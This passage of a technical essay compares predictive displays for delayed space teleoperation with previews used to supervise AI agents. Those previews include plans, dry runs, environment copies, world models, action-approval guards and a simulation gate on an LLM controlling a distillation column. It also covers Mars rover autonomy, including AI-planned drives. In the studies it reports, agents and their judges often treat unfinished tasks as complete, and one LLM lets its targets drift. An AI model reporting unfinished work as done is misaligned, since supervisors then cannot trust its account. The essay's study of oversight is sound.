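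In *The phantom robot*, Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990) replaced the line drawing with a detailed, shaded model of a PUMA industrial arm. The operator steered this phantom without delay, and the real arm followed. In a simple tapping task with a long delay, the phantom significantly improved performance while the arm moved through free space. For general work in three dimensions, the researchers thought operators would need two camera views or a stereoscopic picture. Black's subjects had also misjudged depth, lowering pegs in front of the hole or behind it.

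The phantom is useful only if it lines up with the video. At JPL, the operator aligned the two by clicking on points on the model and the matching points in the camera picture. The computer calculated a matrix of 12 numbers that converts positions in space into positions on the screen. Each pair of points supplies two equations, so the operator had to mark at least six pairs. Kim and colleagues also offered a wire-frame phantom, which left the real arm visible behind it.

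In May 1993, Kim and Bejczy tried the method over a distance of about 4,000 kilometres. An operator at JPL in California controlled a robot at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, through a delay of several seconds, to service a mock satellite. The test demonstrated the method on a realistic job but did not measure how much time the display saved.

### Running ahead of the robot

A simulated arm can move at a different speed from the real arm. In their University of Michigan patent, *Tele-autonomous system and method employing time/position synchrony/desynchrony*, Conway, Volz and Walker describe three foot pedals that let the operator work ahead of the robot.

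The time clutch removes the speed limit on the simulated arm. The operator traces a path as fast as their skill allows, and the computer stores it as a list of positions, which the real arm then follows as fast as it can. A faint line on the screen, called a smoke trail, marks the path.

The position clutch lets the operator move the simulated arm without recording the movement, which helps when trying several angles before a delicate approach. When the operator releases the pedal, recording resumes from the new position, and the computer fills in a movement that connects the old path to that position, so the real arm never repeats the operator's hesitations. If the real arm reaches the end of the recorded path before recording resumes, it waits.

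The time brake deletes commands that the real arm has not yet carried out, starting with the newest. On the screen, the simulated arm runs backwards along its trail.

Suppose, for example, that the arm has to touch five switches in a row. It takes 10 seconds to move from one switch to the next, and signals take 1.5 seconds each way. The operator presses the time clutch and traces each of the four stretches between switches in 4 seconds. After 16 seconds the trail has reached the fifth switch, while the real arm is about halfway between the second and the third. Then a loose cable drifts across the last stretch. The operator presses the time brake until the simulated arm has backed up to the near side of the cable, then releases it and traces a way around. The real arm continues with the earlier switches and will not reach the last stretch for another 15 seconds.

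If the cable had drifted directly in front of the real arm, the brake would have been much less useful, because the operator would have seen the cable 1.5 seconds late and the stop signal would have taken another 1.5 seconds to arrive. Working further ahead gives the operator more time to revise the path, but it also requires the scene to stay unchanged for longer.

*Tele-autonomous systems* describes the same clutches, and its abstract reports that they improved performance even without a delay. An operator can often trace an easy movement faster than the robot can make it, and use the time saved on a harder one. Conway and colleagues also let the operator mark a point on the path where the robot should run a stored routine, such as pushing a switch. If the routine uses the robot's own sensors, the operator is supervising in the strict sense.

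### ROTEX and ETS-VII

ROTEX, the German robot with the 6 to 7 second delay, worked inside a laboratory module on the Space Shuttle. Its gripper carried sensors for distance, touch and force. In some experiments, operators on the ground guided a simulated arm, and the real arm used its sensors to refine their rough commands. Its tasks included assembling a small truss, working an electrical connector and catching a free-floating object.

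Catching the object required predicting where both it and the arm would go. If the object drifted at 2 centimetres a second, it would be 12 to 14 centimetres from its position in a picture 6 to 7 seconds old. Penin and Matsumoto (2002), in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, point out that such estimates require almost perfect knowledge of how things move. That is possible for a floating object that nothing touches, but much harder once the robot makes contact.

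ETS-VII, a Japanese satellite launched in 1997, carried a robot arm on the outside. Penin and Matsumoto put the usual delay for such robots at 5 to 7 seconds. The radio link for the robot experiments carried 1.5 million bits a second, and two video pictures used most of that. One refreshed three times a second and the other once. The ground station sent four commands a second, so with a 6-second delay, it had sent 24 commands before the operator could see the effect of the first.

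Penin also used ETS-VII to test virtual forces, which a computer calculates and applies through the operator's handle, for instance to guide the hand along a planned path. Because the computer is at the operator's station, these forces arrive without delay, unlike forces fed back from the real arm.

The two flights are good evidence that people on the ground can do useful work despite delays of this length. They are weaker evidence that the displays help, because the robots' own sensors and control loops also contributed to the results.

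### Which predictions help a driver

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving robots first became significantly slower and less accurate at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Pennington's subjects had switched to move-and-wait at about the same delay.

Matheson and colleagues had 12 students drive a real rover around obstacles using video delayed by 3 seconds. One display drew the rover's predicted outline on the delayed video. The other cropped and stretched the delayed video to imitate the view from the predicted position. Both displays closed at least half the gap in median completion time between delayed and live video, without a clear effect on how close the rover came to obstacles. The true benefit may be larger, because everyone drove with live video last, after the most practice.

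Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, asked what a display should predict. Twenty-four novices drove a simulated rover across lunar terrain with a delay of 2.56 seconds. Besides plain delayed video, they used three displays. The timing display showed each key press moving along a bar until its effect appeared in the video. The path display drew the route the rover would take if everything went perfectly. The envelope display surrounded that route with a cone showing how far the rover might stray because of slipping wheels or rough ground. The table gives averages, except for the last row.

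| | Video only | Timing | Path | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 198.5 | 204.2 | 138.3 | 184.8 |
| Pauses of at least 2.56 seconds | 7.8 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Mental demand (0 to 20) | 13.2 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Drivers who ran out of time | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Only the path display made drivers significantly faster. Drivers with the path display paused less often, but pauses lasted about as long with every display. The timing display gave drivers enough information to work out where the rover would go, but they had to do this in their heads. Some drivers with plain video also did this, and one imagined a "ghost car" driving ahead of the rover.

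The envelope represented the model's errors better than the path did, and drivers found it less demanding than plain video, but it did not make them significantly faster. One driver said they ended up looking mainly at a single point in the middle. Cardinaels and colleagues conclude that a display improves control only if it shows clearly where the robot will be. The result may depend on their course, though. Cliffs and barriers kept the rover on the route, so a driver who ignored the margin of error lost time at worst. On the real Moon, it could be worth driving more slowly to know that the rover might slide into a crater.

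Newer systems predict more of the scene. *Earth to Moon Bilateral Teleoperation for Lunar Assembly* (2026) describes a system for delays of about 3 to 10 seconds, in which the operator drives without delay in a virtual landscape that includes rocks and deep pits. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests whether off-the-shelf video models can generate the predicted picture. Such a picture could spare the operator from combining a drawing with old video. But its errors could also be harder to notice, because an invented stretch of clear ground may look real, whereas a misplaced wire frame visibly fails to match the video.

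### When the prediction is wrong

A prediction can fail because the model of the robot is inaccurate. The displays that Matheson and colleagues tested assumed flat, level ground. Each prediction restarted from the latest picture, so errors could build up only over the 3-second delay. But at 20 kilometres an hour, the top speed planned for the lunar rover, the vehicle covers almost 17 metres in that time, so a 5-degree error in the modelled direction would put the prediction about 1.5 metres off to the side.

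Arms in space are hard to model for other reasons. They are light and therefore flexible, they have some play in their joints, and changes in temperature distort them. As a result, the hand may not be where the joint sensors indicate. Penin and Matsumoto recommend putting visible marks on the arm and using a camera to find the hand's true position, which can be used to correct the model.

Small errors matter most when the arm touches something. If a surface is 5 millimetres closer than the model shows, and the operator moves the simulated hand until it just touches, the real hand's commanded position is 5 millimetres inside the surface. For an arm that behaves like a spring, the force is its stiffness times the error. A stiff arm, at 20 newtons per millimetre, would press with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms. A more compliant arm, one that yields more easily, would press with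 only 5 newtons at a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre. Kim and colleagues used compliance for contact and insertion, and relied on the predictive display for free motion.

A model can also predict the contact force and feed it to the operator's hand immediately. Buzan developed a predictive aid with force feedback in *Control of telemanipulators with time delay*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Sheridan. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a newer method in its review of earlier work. The computer builds a local model of the surface from the remote robot's sensor data. The operator feels the modelled surface immediately, and the robot carries out only commands that are consistent with the model. The quality of the sensor data still limits the quality of the feedback.

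Finally, the scene may change. The displays at JPL moved the phantom through a still picture, so everything else stayed where the camera had last shown it. If a loose cable moved into the arm's path after the camera took the picture, the phantom would pass through empty space on the screen but the real arm would hit the cable, however accurate the model of the arm was.

### The Roseborough dilemma

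Predictive displays have a problem that Penin and Matsumoto call the Roseborough dilemma and trace to Buzan's thesis. If the model behind the display is poor, the operator's commands may be useless or make the arm press too hard against its surroundings. If the model is almost perfect, engineers can program the whole task in advance and do not need an operator.

They reply that no model is perfect in practice and that an imperfect one still helps. An imperfect model shows the operator an approximate picture until the real one arrives, so the operator doesn't have to imagine where the arm must be. The remote machine then corrects for the remaining error through local control such as compliance.

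When the delay is long, the computer needs some description of the task to interpret the operator's movements, for example that the next step is to push a plug into a socket. A complete description would amount to a program for the whole job, so Penin and Matsumoto recommend describing only as much of the task as the computer needs to help the operator.

Their reply holds as long as the errors are small enough for the machine to tolerate. A compliant wrist can cope with a hole a few millimetres out of place, but not with a jammed bolt or a panel installed differently from the drawings. The operator is most valuable in such cases, because a person can recognise that the plan no longer fits and choose another. But the operator can recognise this only after the delayed video arrives, so it still makes sense to pause before a step that would be hard to undo.

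A drawback of compliance is that when the arm yields, it no longer does exactly what the operator commanded. An operator who does not know how it yields may mistake the difference for a fault.

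## Previewing what an AI agent will do

An AI agent's commands usually take effect immediately, so its supervisor needs a preview rather than a predictive display. The four main kinds of preview are a written plan, a diff or dry run, execution in a copy of the environment, and a learned model's forecast.

### One database change, previewed four ways

Suppose a charity has a database of 52,000 donors, with each donor's full name in a single field. The charity asks an agent to split the names into separate fields for first and last names, then delete the old field. Programmers call such a change to a database's structure a migration.

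A written plan lists the steps an agent intends to take. For example, an agent plans to add fields for first and last names, copy the existing names into them and delete the old field. The plan looks sensible but leaves out how the agent will split the names. The agent later writes a command that splits each name at the first space, so Mary Ann Smith gets the last name "Ann Smith". Nobody could have caught this error in the plan, because the agent had not yet written the command.

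A diff shows the exact text that the agent wants to add or remove, so a careful reader could find the faulty rule. A dry run works through a command without saving anything and reports what would change, in this case 52,000 records. Both can be accurate without showing the consequences of the change. If 300 of the donors are companies with one-word names, they will have no last name, and the charity's website may reject them. A dry run can also go out of date. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an agent's knowledge of the software may be out of date by the time it acts, for example because a permission prompt appears after it has made its plan.

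Execution in a copy shows what the migration does to a duplicate of the database. The supervisor can look up Mary Ann Smith, connect a test version of the website and see it reject the companies. But nobody donates through the duplicate, so it doesn't reveal that the live donation page keeps writing to the old field and that donations will start to fail as soon as the agent deletes it.

A learned model predicts an action's result without running the action, so it doesn't need a copy of the system. Given the current screen and a click on "Run migration", it might predict a message that the migration succeeded. But the prediction is a guess based on similar cases. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete fields and the screen doesn't show this, the model will probably still predict success.

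### Shared plans and action guards

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, combines a preview of the plan with checks on single actions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of co-planning in which the user can edit the agent's plan and must accept it before the agent starts. The user must also approve any new plan the agent needs partway through.

Action guards cover some of what a plan leaves out. The developer marks each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model decides whether each click needs the user's approval. A guard could stop the charity's agent just before it deletes the old field. The user could then check the actual command, but would still have to notice what was wrong with it.

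Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. A second language model simulated the user.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user based on a stronger model | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question | 51.9% |

The agent asked the simulated user with notes for help in only 10% of tasks. But in 18% of tasks, the agent had no final answer and that user supplied it, so reviewing the plan explains only part of the gain. A simulated user who reads every plan with a solution at hand is also a more capable reviewer than most people would be.

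In a study with 12 real users, participants often edited the plan to add their own preferences, and several found this easy. Some complained that the agent ignored their changes. Participants wanted guards on payments and emails, but half thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. One participant noticed the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. The tasks match those that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used, so the two papers probably describe the same sessions and should not count as separate evidence.

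*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a larger experiment, tested more directly whether involving people improves the result. In it, 248 people worked with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The experiment varied whether people took part in planning, execution or both. Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution. But it did not make their trust match whether the outcome was correct, and He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled them. Taking part also required considerable mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse. The charity's plan is similarly plausible, so a reviewer would have to know something about names or databases to question it.

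### Forecasting the next screen

A world model, in this context, predicts the next state of a piece of software from its current state and a proposed action. WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues published in 2025, applied the idea to web agents. The agent proposes several actions, a language model describes the likely result of each, and a judge chooses the action with the best predicted result. The judge is usually another language model, so most research on these forecasts tests whether they help agents choose actions, not whether they help people supervise agents.

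Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a model on Word, Excel and PowerPoint to predict the result of an agent's action. The model first describes what will change and then draws the next screen. In one example, the agent's task is to protect a workbook with a password. The model draws the screen that would follow a click on each of several buttons, and the agent chooses "Protect Workbook" because only that button's screen leads towards the goal.

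The predicted descriptions scored only 0.69 out of 1 for agreement with reference descriptions of the real change, up from 0.60 before training. When an agent read the predicted description instead of seeing the real screen, it chose the same action only 47% to 56% of the time, depending on the agent. The table gives the share of tasks that four agents completed.

| Model behind the agent | No forecast | Predicted picture | Picture and description |
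|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6% | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

The picture alone helped every agent, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Adding the description reduced the benefit, and two agents did worse than with no forecast. Guan and colleagues suggest that the picture and the description sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up. All four agents used models that are now old, so stronger models may handle conflicting forecasts better.

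A more basic problem is that a screen doesn't show everything that determines what happens next. Suppose two phones show the same empty text box, but one has an address on its clipboard and the other a telephone number. Pressing "paste" has a different result on each, yet a model that sees only the screen and the action has to make the same prediction for both. *The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested three world models on 800 such pairs built from real Android apps. None of the models predicted both results correctly for any pair.

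Giving the models the full history of earlier actions raised this to between 5% and 16%. Liu and colleagues then trained a separate model to work out the hidden state from the history, raising it to between 60% and 77%. The effect on whole tasks was smaller. In AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.4 completed 56.0% without a world model, 58.6% with one (three more tasks), and 60.6% when the world model also received the hidden state.

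Other systems predict further ahead. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes a model that forecasts all the consequences of a proposed web action, up to the end of the task. This would be more useful to a supervisor than one predicted screen, if the forecasts were reliable.

### When even a perfect forecast adds little

When an agent does better with a world model, the improvement may come from the judge that compares the actions. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the world model and the judge on 3,000 recorded steps from Android apps. The agent's first choice matched the recorded action in 43.8% of steps. This rose by 2.5 percentage points when Claude Opus 4.8 chose among up to three candidates with the help of predicted screens. A judge they trained on recorded choices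 reached 50.1% without predicted screens.

A second version of the judge was trained with the predicted screens as an added input. Its score for telling matching actions from others differed from the first version's by less than 0.001, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge without forecasts raised success on whole AndroidWorld tasks by 5.8 to 16.4 points, depending on the agent. These tests covered only single-step forecasts, so longer forecasts might still help.

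Better forecasts might still have helped. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, 2026) tested this by replacing the forecasts with the actual results. They ran each candidate action in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, and saved the resulting screens. They then restored the machine to its earlier state and showed the screens to the judge. The table gives success rates on 360 desktop tasks for agents based on Qwen3-VL-32B, with and without a written tutorial for each task.

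| What the judge saw | Without tutorial | With tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| No preview | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Forecast in words, one step ahead | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Forecast in words, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real screens, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Real screens, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

Results varied by a point or more between repeated runs, so the small differences mean little. Seeing two real steps ahead helped somewhat without a tutorial but made practically no difference with one. In a retest without tutorials, WebDreamer scored 47.0% and 47.5%, about the same as no preview.

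Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had been shown the real future. Most often, the agent and its judge treated an unfinished task as complete. The judge also repeated failed actions. A preview therefore helps only if whoever reads it can tell a good outcome from a bad one. All the judges were fairly small models from one family, with no special training for judging, and stronger models may make better use of the same screens.

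### A simulated distillation column as a gatekeeper

A preview can also be checked against fixed rules. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested this on a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates two liquids by boiling. The lighter liquid should make up 99% of the top product and only 1% of the bottom product. Every five minutes, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed target purities for both products. A conventional controller then adjusted the flows in the column to work towards these targets, so the language model never controlled the equipment directly.

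Each proposal has to pass a gate:

1. The gate copies the current state of the column into a second simulation, known as a twin.
2. It runs the twin 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets and assumes that the incoming feed stays as it is.
3. It checks the result against nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the amount of liquid at each end, and what is physically possible for the flows and equipment.
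4. If the twin breaks any constraint, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last targets it accepted and records the reason.

Rosenthal compared four controllers. The first was PID control, a standard method that reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. The second was model predictive control (MPC), which uses a simplified model of the column to plan its adjustments. The third added the language model to MPC, and the fourth added the gate as well. The table shows the products' total deviation from their targets over an hour, after three changes in the feed, so lower numbers are better.

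| Change in the feed | PID | MPC | Language model | Language model with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less flow | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.061 |
| 10% more of the lighter liquid | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10% less of the lighter liquid | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The gate never made the error larger in these cases because it blocked 11 of the language model's 12 proposals in every run and kept the original targets. The language model had no influence after its first proposal, so the last column mostly measures the underlying controller. That column still differs from the MPC column, so something else, perhaps the tuning, must have differed between those runs.

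Away from normal operating conditions, the result depended on the task. When the column started far from its targets, the language model without the gate had about a third of the error of MPC, but roughly half of its runs failed, which may make that figure look better than it should. When the column was already on target and the feed changed, its error was about ten times that of MPC. This fits the Roseborough dilemma. Near the targets, the simplified model is accurate enough for a conventional controller to work alone, but further away it is less accurate, so a flexible supervisor has more scope to help.

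The gate's clearest success came at a difficult operating point, after the feed rose by 20%. In 6 of 10 runs without the gate, the language model treated the disturbed purity as its new target and followed it further and further from the correct one. The gate cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49. But it allowed the first part of the drift, because each small change looked safe for the next 30 minutes. The danger came from the proposals that would follow, which the twin did not simulate. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted targets had also drifted, and no run returned to the correct purity within the hour.

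Rosenthal then added one clarifying instruction to the language model's prompt and ran it without the gate. The drift disappeared in all ten runs, and the median error fell to 0.13. In this case, a clearer instruction worked better than the preview.

The gate also blocked harmless proposals. Of its 590 blocks, 534 happened because the target of 99% purity was also the upper safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, the gate rejected the correct targets at the start of all 50 runs, and the runs ended there. Rosenthal recommends setting targets slightly inside the limits. The twin was an exact copy of a simulated column, so none of these problems came from errors in the model. With a real column, such errors would cause additional problems.

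### What a copy leaves out

Software environments can be duplicated much more closely than the surroundings of a robot in space, which engineers could only model. In the virtual machines that Nguyen and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of the previewed states differed from the live ones, mostly in details such as advertisements and page colours. A preview of an agent's work on files inside one machine can therefore be more accurate than any preview that operators of the phantom robot had.

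The copy cannot show how people and outside services will respond, however. Suppose the charity also wants the agent to email all 52,000 donors and ask them to confirm their names. The charity has to switch off email in the test copy, or the preview itself will contact the donors. The supervisor can then check the text and the recipient list, but cannot find out how many people will take the message for a scam or whether email providers will block it. Payments have the same problem, because a test service may accept a card that the real bank refuses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that researchers have often tested verification and recovery only in environments they can reset, so good results there may not carry over to live services.

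Operators of the phantom robot could check the prediction against the delayed video when it arrived. The charity can check its migration in a similar way. Many databases can hold changes as provisional until somebody confirms them, so the agent can run the migration, compare the number of changed records with the number from the dry run, and cancel if they differ. Emails can't be cancelled once they are sent, so the charity can instead send a first batch of 50 and read the replies before sending more, which is move-and-wait with a small step size.

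## Driving rovers on the Moon and Mars

A charity sending emails can choose how many to send before it stops to read the replies. Rover operators have less choice because commands and results take time to travel between Earth and the rover. The round trip takes about three seconds for the Moon and can take 40 minutes for Mars. Crews on Earth drove the first lunar rovers with a joystick, but a Mars rover receives a plan for the day and carries it out alone.

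### Lunokhod

The Soviet Union landed two rovers on the Moon, Lunokhod 1 in 1970 and Lunokhod 2 in 1973. Spaceflight Histories describes two crews of five that took turns every two hours. Each crew had a commander, a driver, a navigator, a radio antenna operator and a man who monitored the rover's systems. According to LROC's *Trundling Across the Moon*, Lunokhod 2's controllers worked in Simferopol, Crimea, and a typical crew had another man in reserve.

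The driver saw a new still picture every 7 to 20 seconds, and the rover could travel up to 8 metres between pictures. At 8 metres in 20 seconds, the gap between pictures mattered more than the signal delay. Suppose a rock came into view just after the camera took a picture. The next picture would be taken 20 seconds later and reach Earth 1.5 seconds after that. If the driver needed 2 seconds to react and the stop command took another 1.5 seconds to arrive, the rover would have travelled 10 metres by then. With a picture every 7 seconds, it would have travelled less than 5.

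The operators also needed the rover to carry out their commands. Air & Space's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop* describes how the crew of Lunokhod 2 spotted a crater ahead and ordered the rover to stop, but it did not stop immediately. The crew had been driving much faster than Lunokhod 1's crew did.

Lunokhod 1 had a safeguard that did not depend on the crew's reactions. EBSCO's *Soviet Rover Lunokhod 1 Lands on the Moon* reports that the rover braked automatically if it tilted more than 45 degrees, then waited for the crew to steer it out of danger.

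### Commanding one task at a time

When the delay is only seconds, a supervisor can hand over one task at a time instead of planning a whole day. Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues describe such a system in *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*. It was built for Robonaut, a humanoid robot at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The supervisor wears a headset and sensor gloves and works with a simulated robot. Software compares the supervisor's first movements with models of known actions, such as reaching for a horizontal handrail. If the match is good enough, the real robot starts the same action using its own cameras and force sensors. Meanwhile, the supervisor can begin the next task, which joins a queue.

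Hambuchen and colleagues compared direct control with the robot's own routine for grasping a handrail.

| | Time (seconds) | Greatest force (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control, no delay | 25 | 117 |
| Direct control, 2-second delay | 48 | 137 |
| Robot's own routine | 35 | 28 |

The routine was slower than a person working without delay but faster than a person using move-and-wait. It also pressed on the handrail with much less force, partly because the person had only a picture and could not feel the contact.

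### Why nobody can steer a rover on Mars

Mars was about 362 million kilometres away in December 2025, so a signal took 20 minutes to get there. NASA's rover Perseverance averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself. If a driver on Earth saw a hazard in a live picture and sent a stop command at once, the rover would travel 62 metres between taking the picture and receiving the command.

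Move-and-wait would be safe but very slow. A 400-metre drive in ten-metre steps would involve 40 waits of 40 minutes each, or almost 27 hours of waiting. This is longer than a Martian day, or sol, of about 24 hours and 40 minutes.

The operators therefore decide beforehand what the rover should do and what should make it stop. A typical cycle has seven steps:

1. Pictures and measurements arrive from Mars. Engineers who specialise in the wheels or the arm check how the last activities went and whether anything is wrong.
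2. Scientists and engineers choose the next goals, such as a rock to examine, and weigh their scientific value against the risks.
3. Rover planners draw a route. They place waypoints, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They also mark keep-out zones and set limits, for instance on how far the rover may tilt.
4. They write the commands and run them in a simulation.
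5. NASA's Deep Space Network, a system of large radio antennas, sends the plan to Mars.
6. The rover carries out the plan alone.
7. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the rover stops that activity and waits. The team finds out why from the next data and starts again at the first step.

Mars teams have time to preview every plan in simulation. They rely on these previews most for the arm, which has much less autonomy than the wheels. According to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), engineers on the ground use detailed models to check that Perseverance's arm will not collide with anything.

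A plan can also cover several sols, which is useful over weekends and holidays. NASA describes a three-sol plan under which Perseverance drove 509.75 metres without intervention from Earth. Such plans are harder to write than three single-sol plans, because the team must allow for more uncertainty about where the rover will be. *A Novel Methodology for Autonomous Planetary Exploration Using Multi-Robot Teams* (2024) gives 699.9 metres as the longest distance the rover had driven without human review.

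### How Perseverance finds its way

Between waypoints, Perseverance can choose its own path. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) explains that the navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead. It checks each wheel separately against the height of the terrain, compares possible routes and steers along the best one. Earlier rovers could also avoid obstacles, but not ones that were close together. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed.

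The software recognises large rocks and steep slopes but not loose sand, so people mark sandy areas as keep-out zones. Another program, visual odometry, compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has actually moved. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover 10 metres but the pictures show that the rover moved only 4 metres, the slip is 60%.

Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the rover had driven over 42.3 kilometres by 11 December 2025, more than 90% of it autonomously. They also give figures for each driving mode.

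| Mode | What the rover does | Distance (km) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around keep-out zones and any hazards it detects | 31.9 | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops if it detects an obstacle | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth whatever its terrain map shows | 9.9 | 23.4% |

In unguarded mode, the rover can map the terrain without acting on the map, and the 90% figure probably includes this kind of driving. The 75% figure is a better measure of how much steering the rover has taken over from people. Both are far above the 6.2% that IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026) gives for the older rover Curiosity.

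On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, a record for one Martian day, and steered itself for 403 of them. By 11 October 2026 it had driven more than 45 kilometres. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that this broke the total-distance record held by Opportunity, which landed in 2004.

### The drives that an AI model planned

Until December 2025, people had always chosen the waypoints for Mars rovers. On 8 and 10 December, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

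Claude received high-resolution pictures from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the ground. From these it identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for earlier Mars rovers.

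The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked where the rover would be and predicted hazards along the route.

JPL writes that Claude planned the route "without the input of human route planners" and mentions no corrections, but Anthropic reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Part of the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover drivers divided that part of the route more finely. A simulation based only on the view from orbit could have missed the same detail, so it helped that the reviewers had evidence Claude lacked.

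Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres in two and a half hours on the second. The rover still evaluated possible paths as it drove, so the drives tested Claude's waypoints together with the engineers' review and the rover's own navigation. Two successful drives cannot show how often Claude would choose a bad route, or whether its routes are better than those of human planners. The engineers estimate that this method will halve route-planning time, but neither account reports a measured saving.

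No later AI-planned drive seems to have attracted similar attention in 2026. In August, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) still cited the 2025 test.

In Sheridan's terms, Claude took over part of the supervisor's planning and teaching. The engineers could still change or reject the plan, as a user can when a coding agent presents a plan for approval. They also had hours to examine a drive of a few hundred metres, which is far more scrutiny than most agents' plans receive.

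### Limits, stops and safe states

The rover drives within limits that the team set in advance, whether a person or a model plans the route. Waypoints and keep-out zones confine it to ground that somebody has examined. If it cannot reach the next waypoint within those limits, it stops instead of looking for a way around through unexamined terrain.

The rover must also meet certain conditions before some actions, such as securing its arm before it drives. In February 2026, the rover worked out its own position by matching its pictures to an orbital map. One of its processors had faulty memory, so the engineers required two runs of the calculation to agree, normally to within 10 centimetres, before the rover could accept the answer. The first run failed because of a memory error, but the next two agreed, and the rover updated its position.

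Wheel slip also limits the rover while it is moving. In autumn 2024, the rover began to climb out of Jezero Crater on a slope that looked easy but turned out to be very loose. Excessive slip ended many drives early. The planners tried driving it across the slope and backwards, and it eventually reached firmer ground near some exposed rocks. At another site, slip exceeded 94%, so 10 metres of wheel movement took the rover less than 60 centimetres. The scientists gave up on the rocks they had wanted to study.

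Limits that are too strict cause unnecessary stops. Perseverance arrived with a maximum tilt of 16 degrees for autonomous driving, based on how Curiosity's test model had performed on sand dunes. For two months in 2024, steeper slopes and dense rocks made autonomous driving impossible. Engineers later ran simulations and raised the limit. In 2021, the rover's arm stopped because a force exceeded its limit by one newton. The cause was a harmless combination of the rover's tilt and the temperature, but similar stops continued until the team calculated limits for that specific movement.

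Operators can also relax a limit for a particular place. In late 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, which stopped two drives. The rover normally stops after such failures so that it doesn't dig itself in with spinning wheels. For the next drive, the planners disabled this stop and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward, and the ground there was firm. The measurements failed for another 26 metres, then recovered as the terrain became more varied.

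A dependable stop also lets the team take risks it would otherwise avoid. In July 2025, scientists wanted to grind the surface of a small rock that was likely to turn under the drill. The engineers considered whether this could damage the rover and concluded that the worst likely result was an automatic stop. When the rock slid, the arm lost pressure against it and stopped. By then, the drill had ground deep enough for the scientists to examine the surface.

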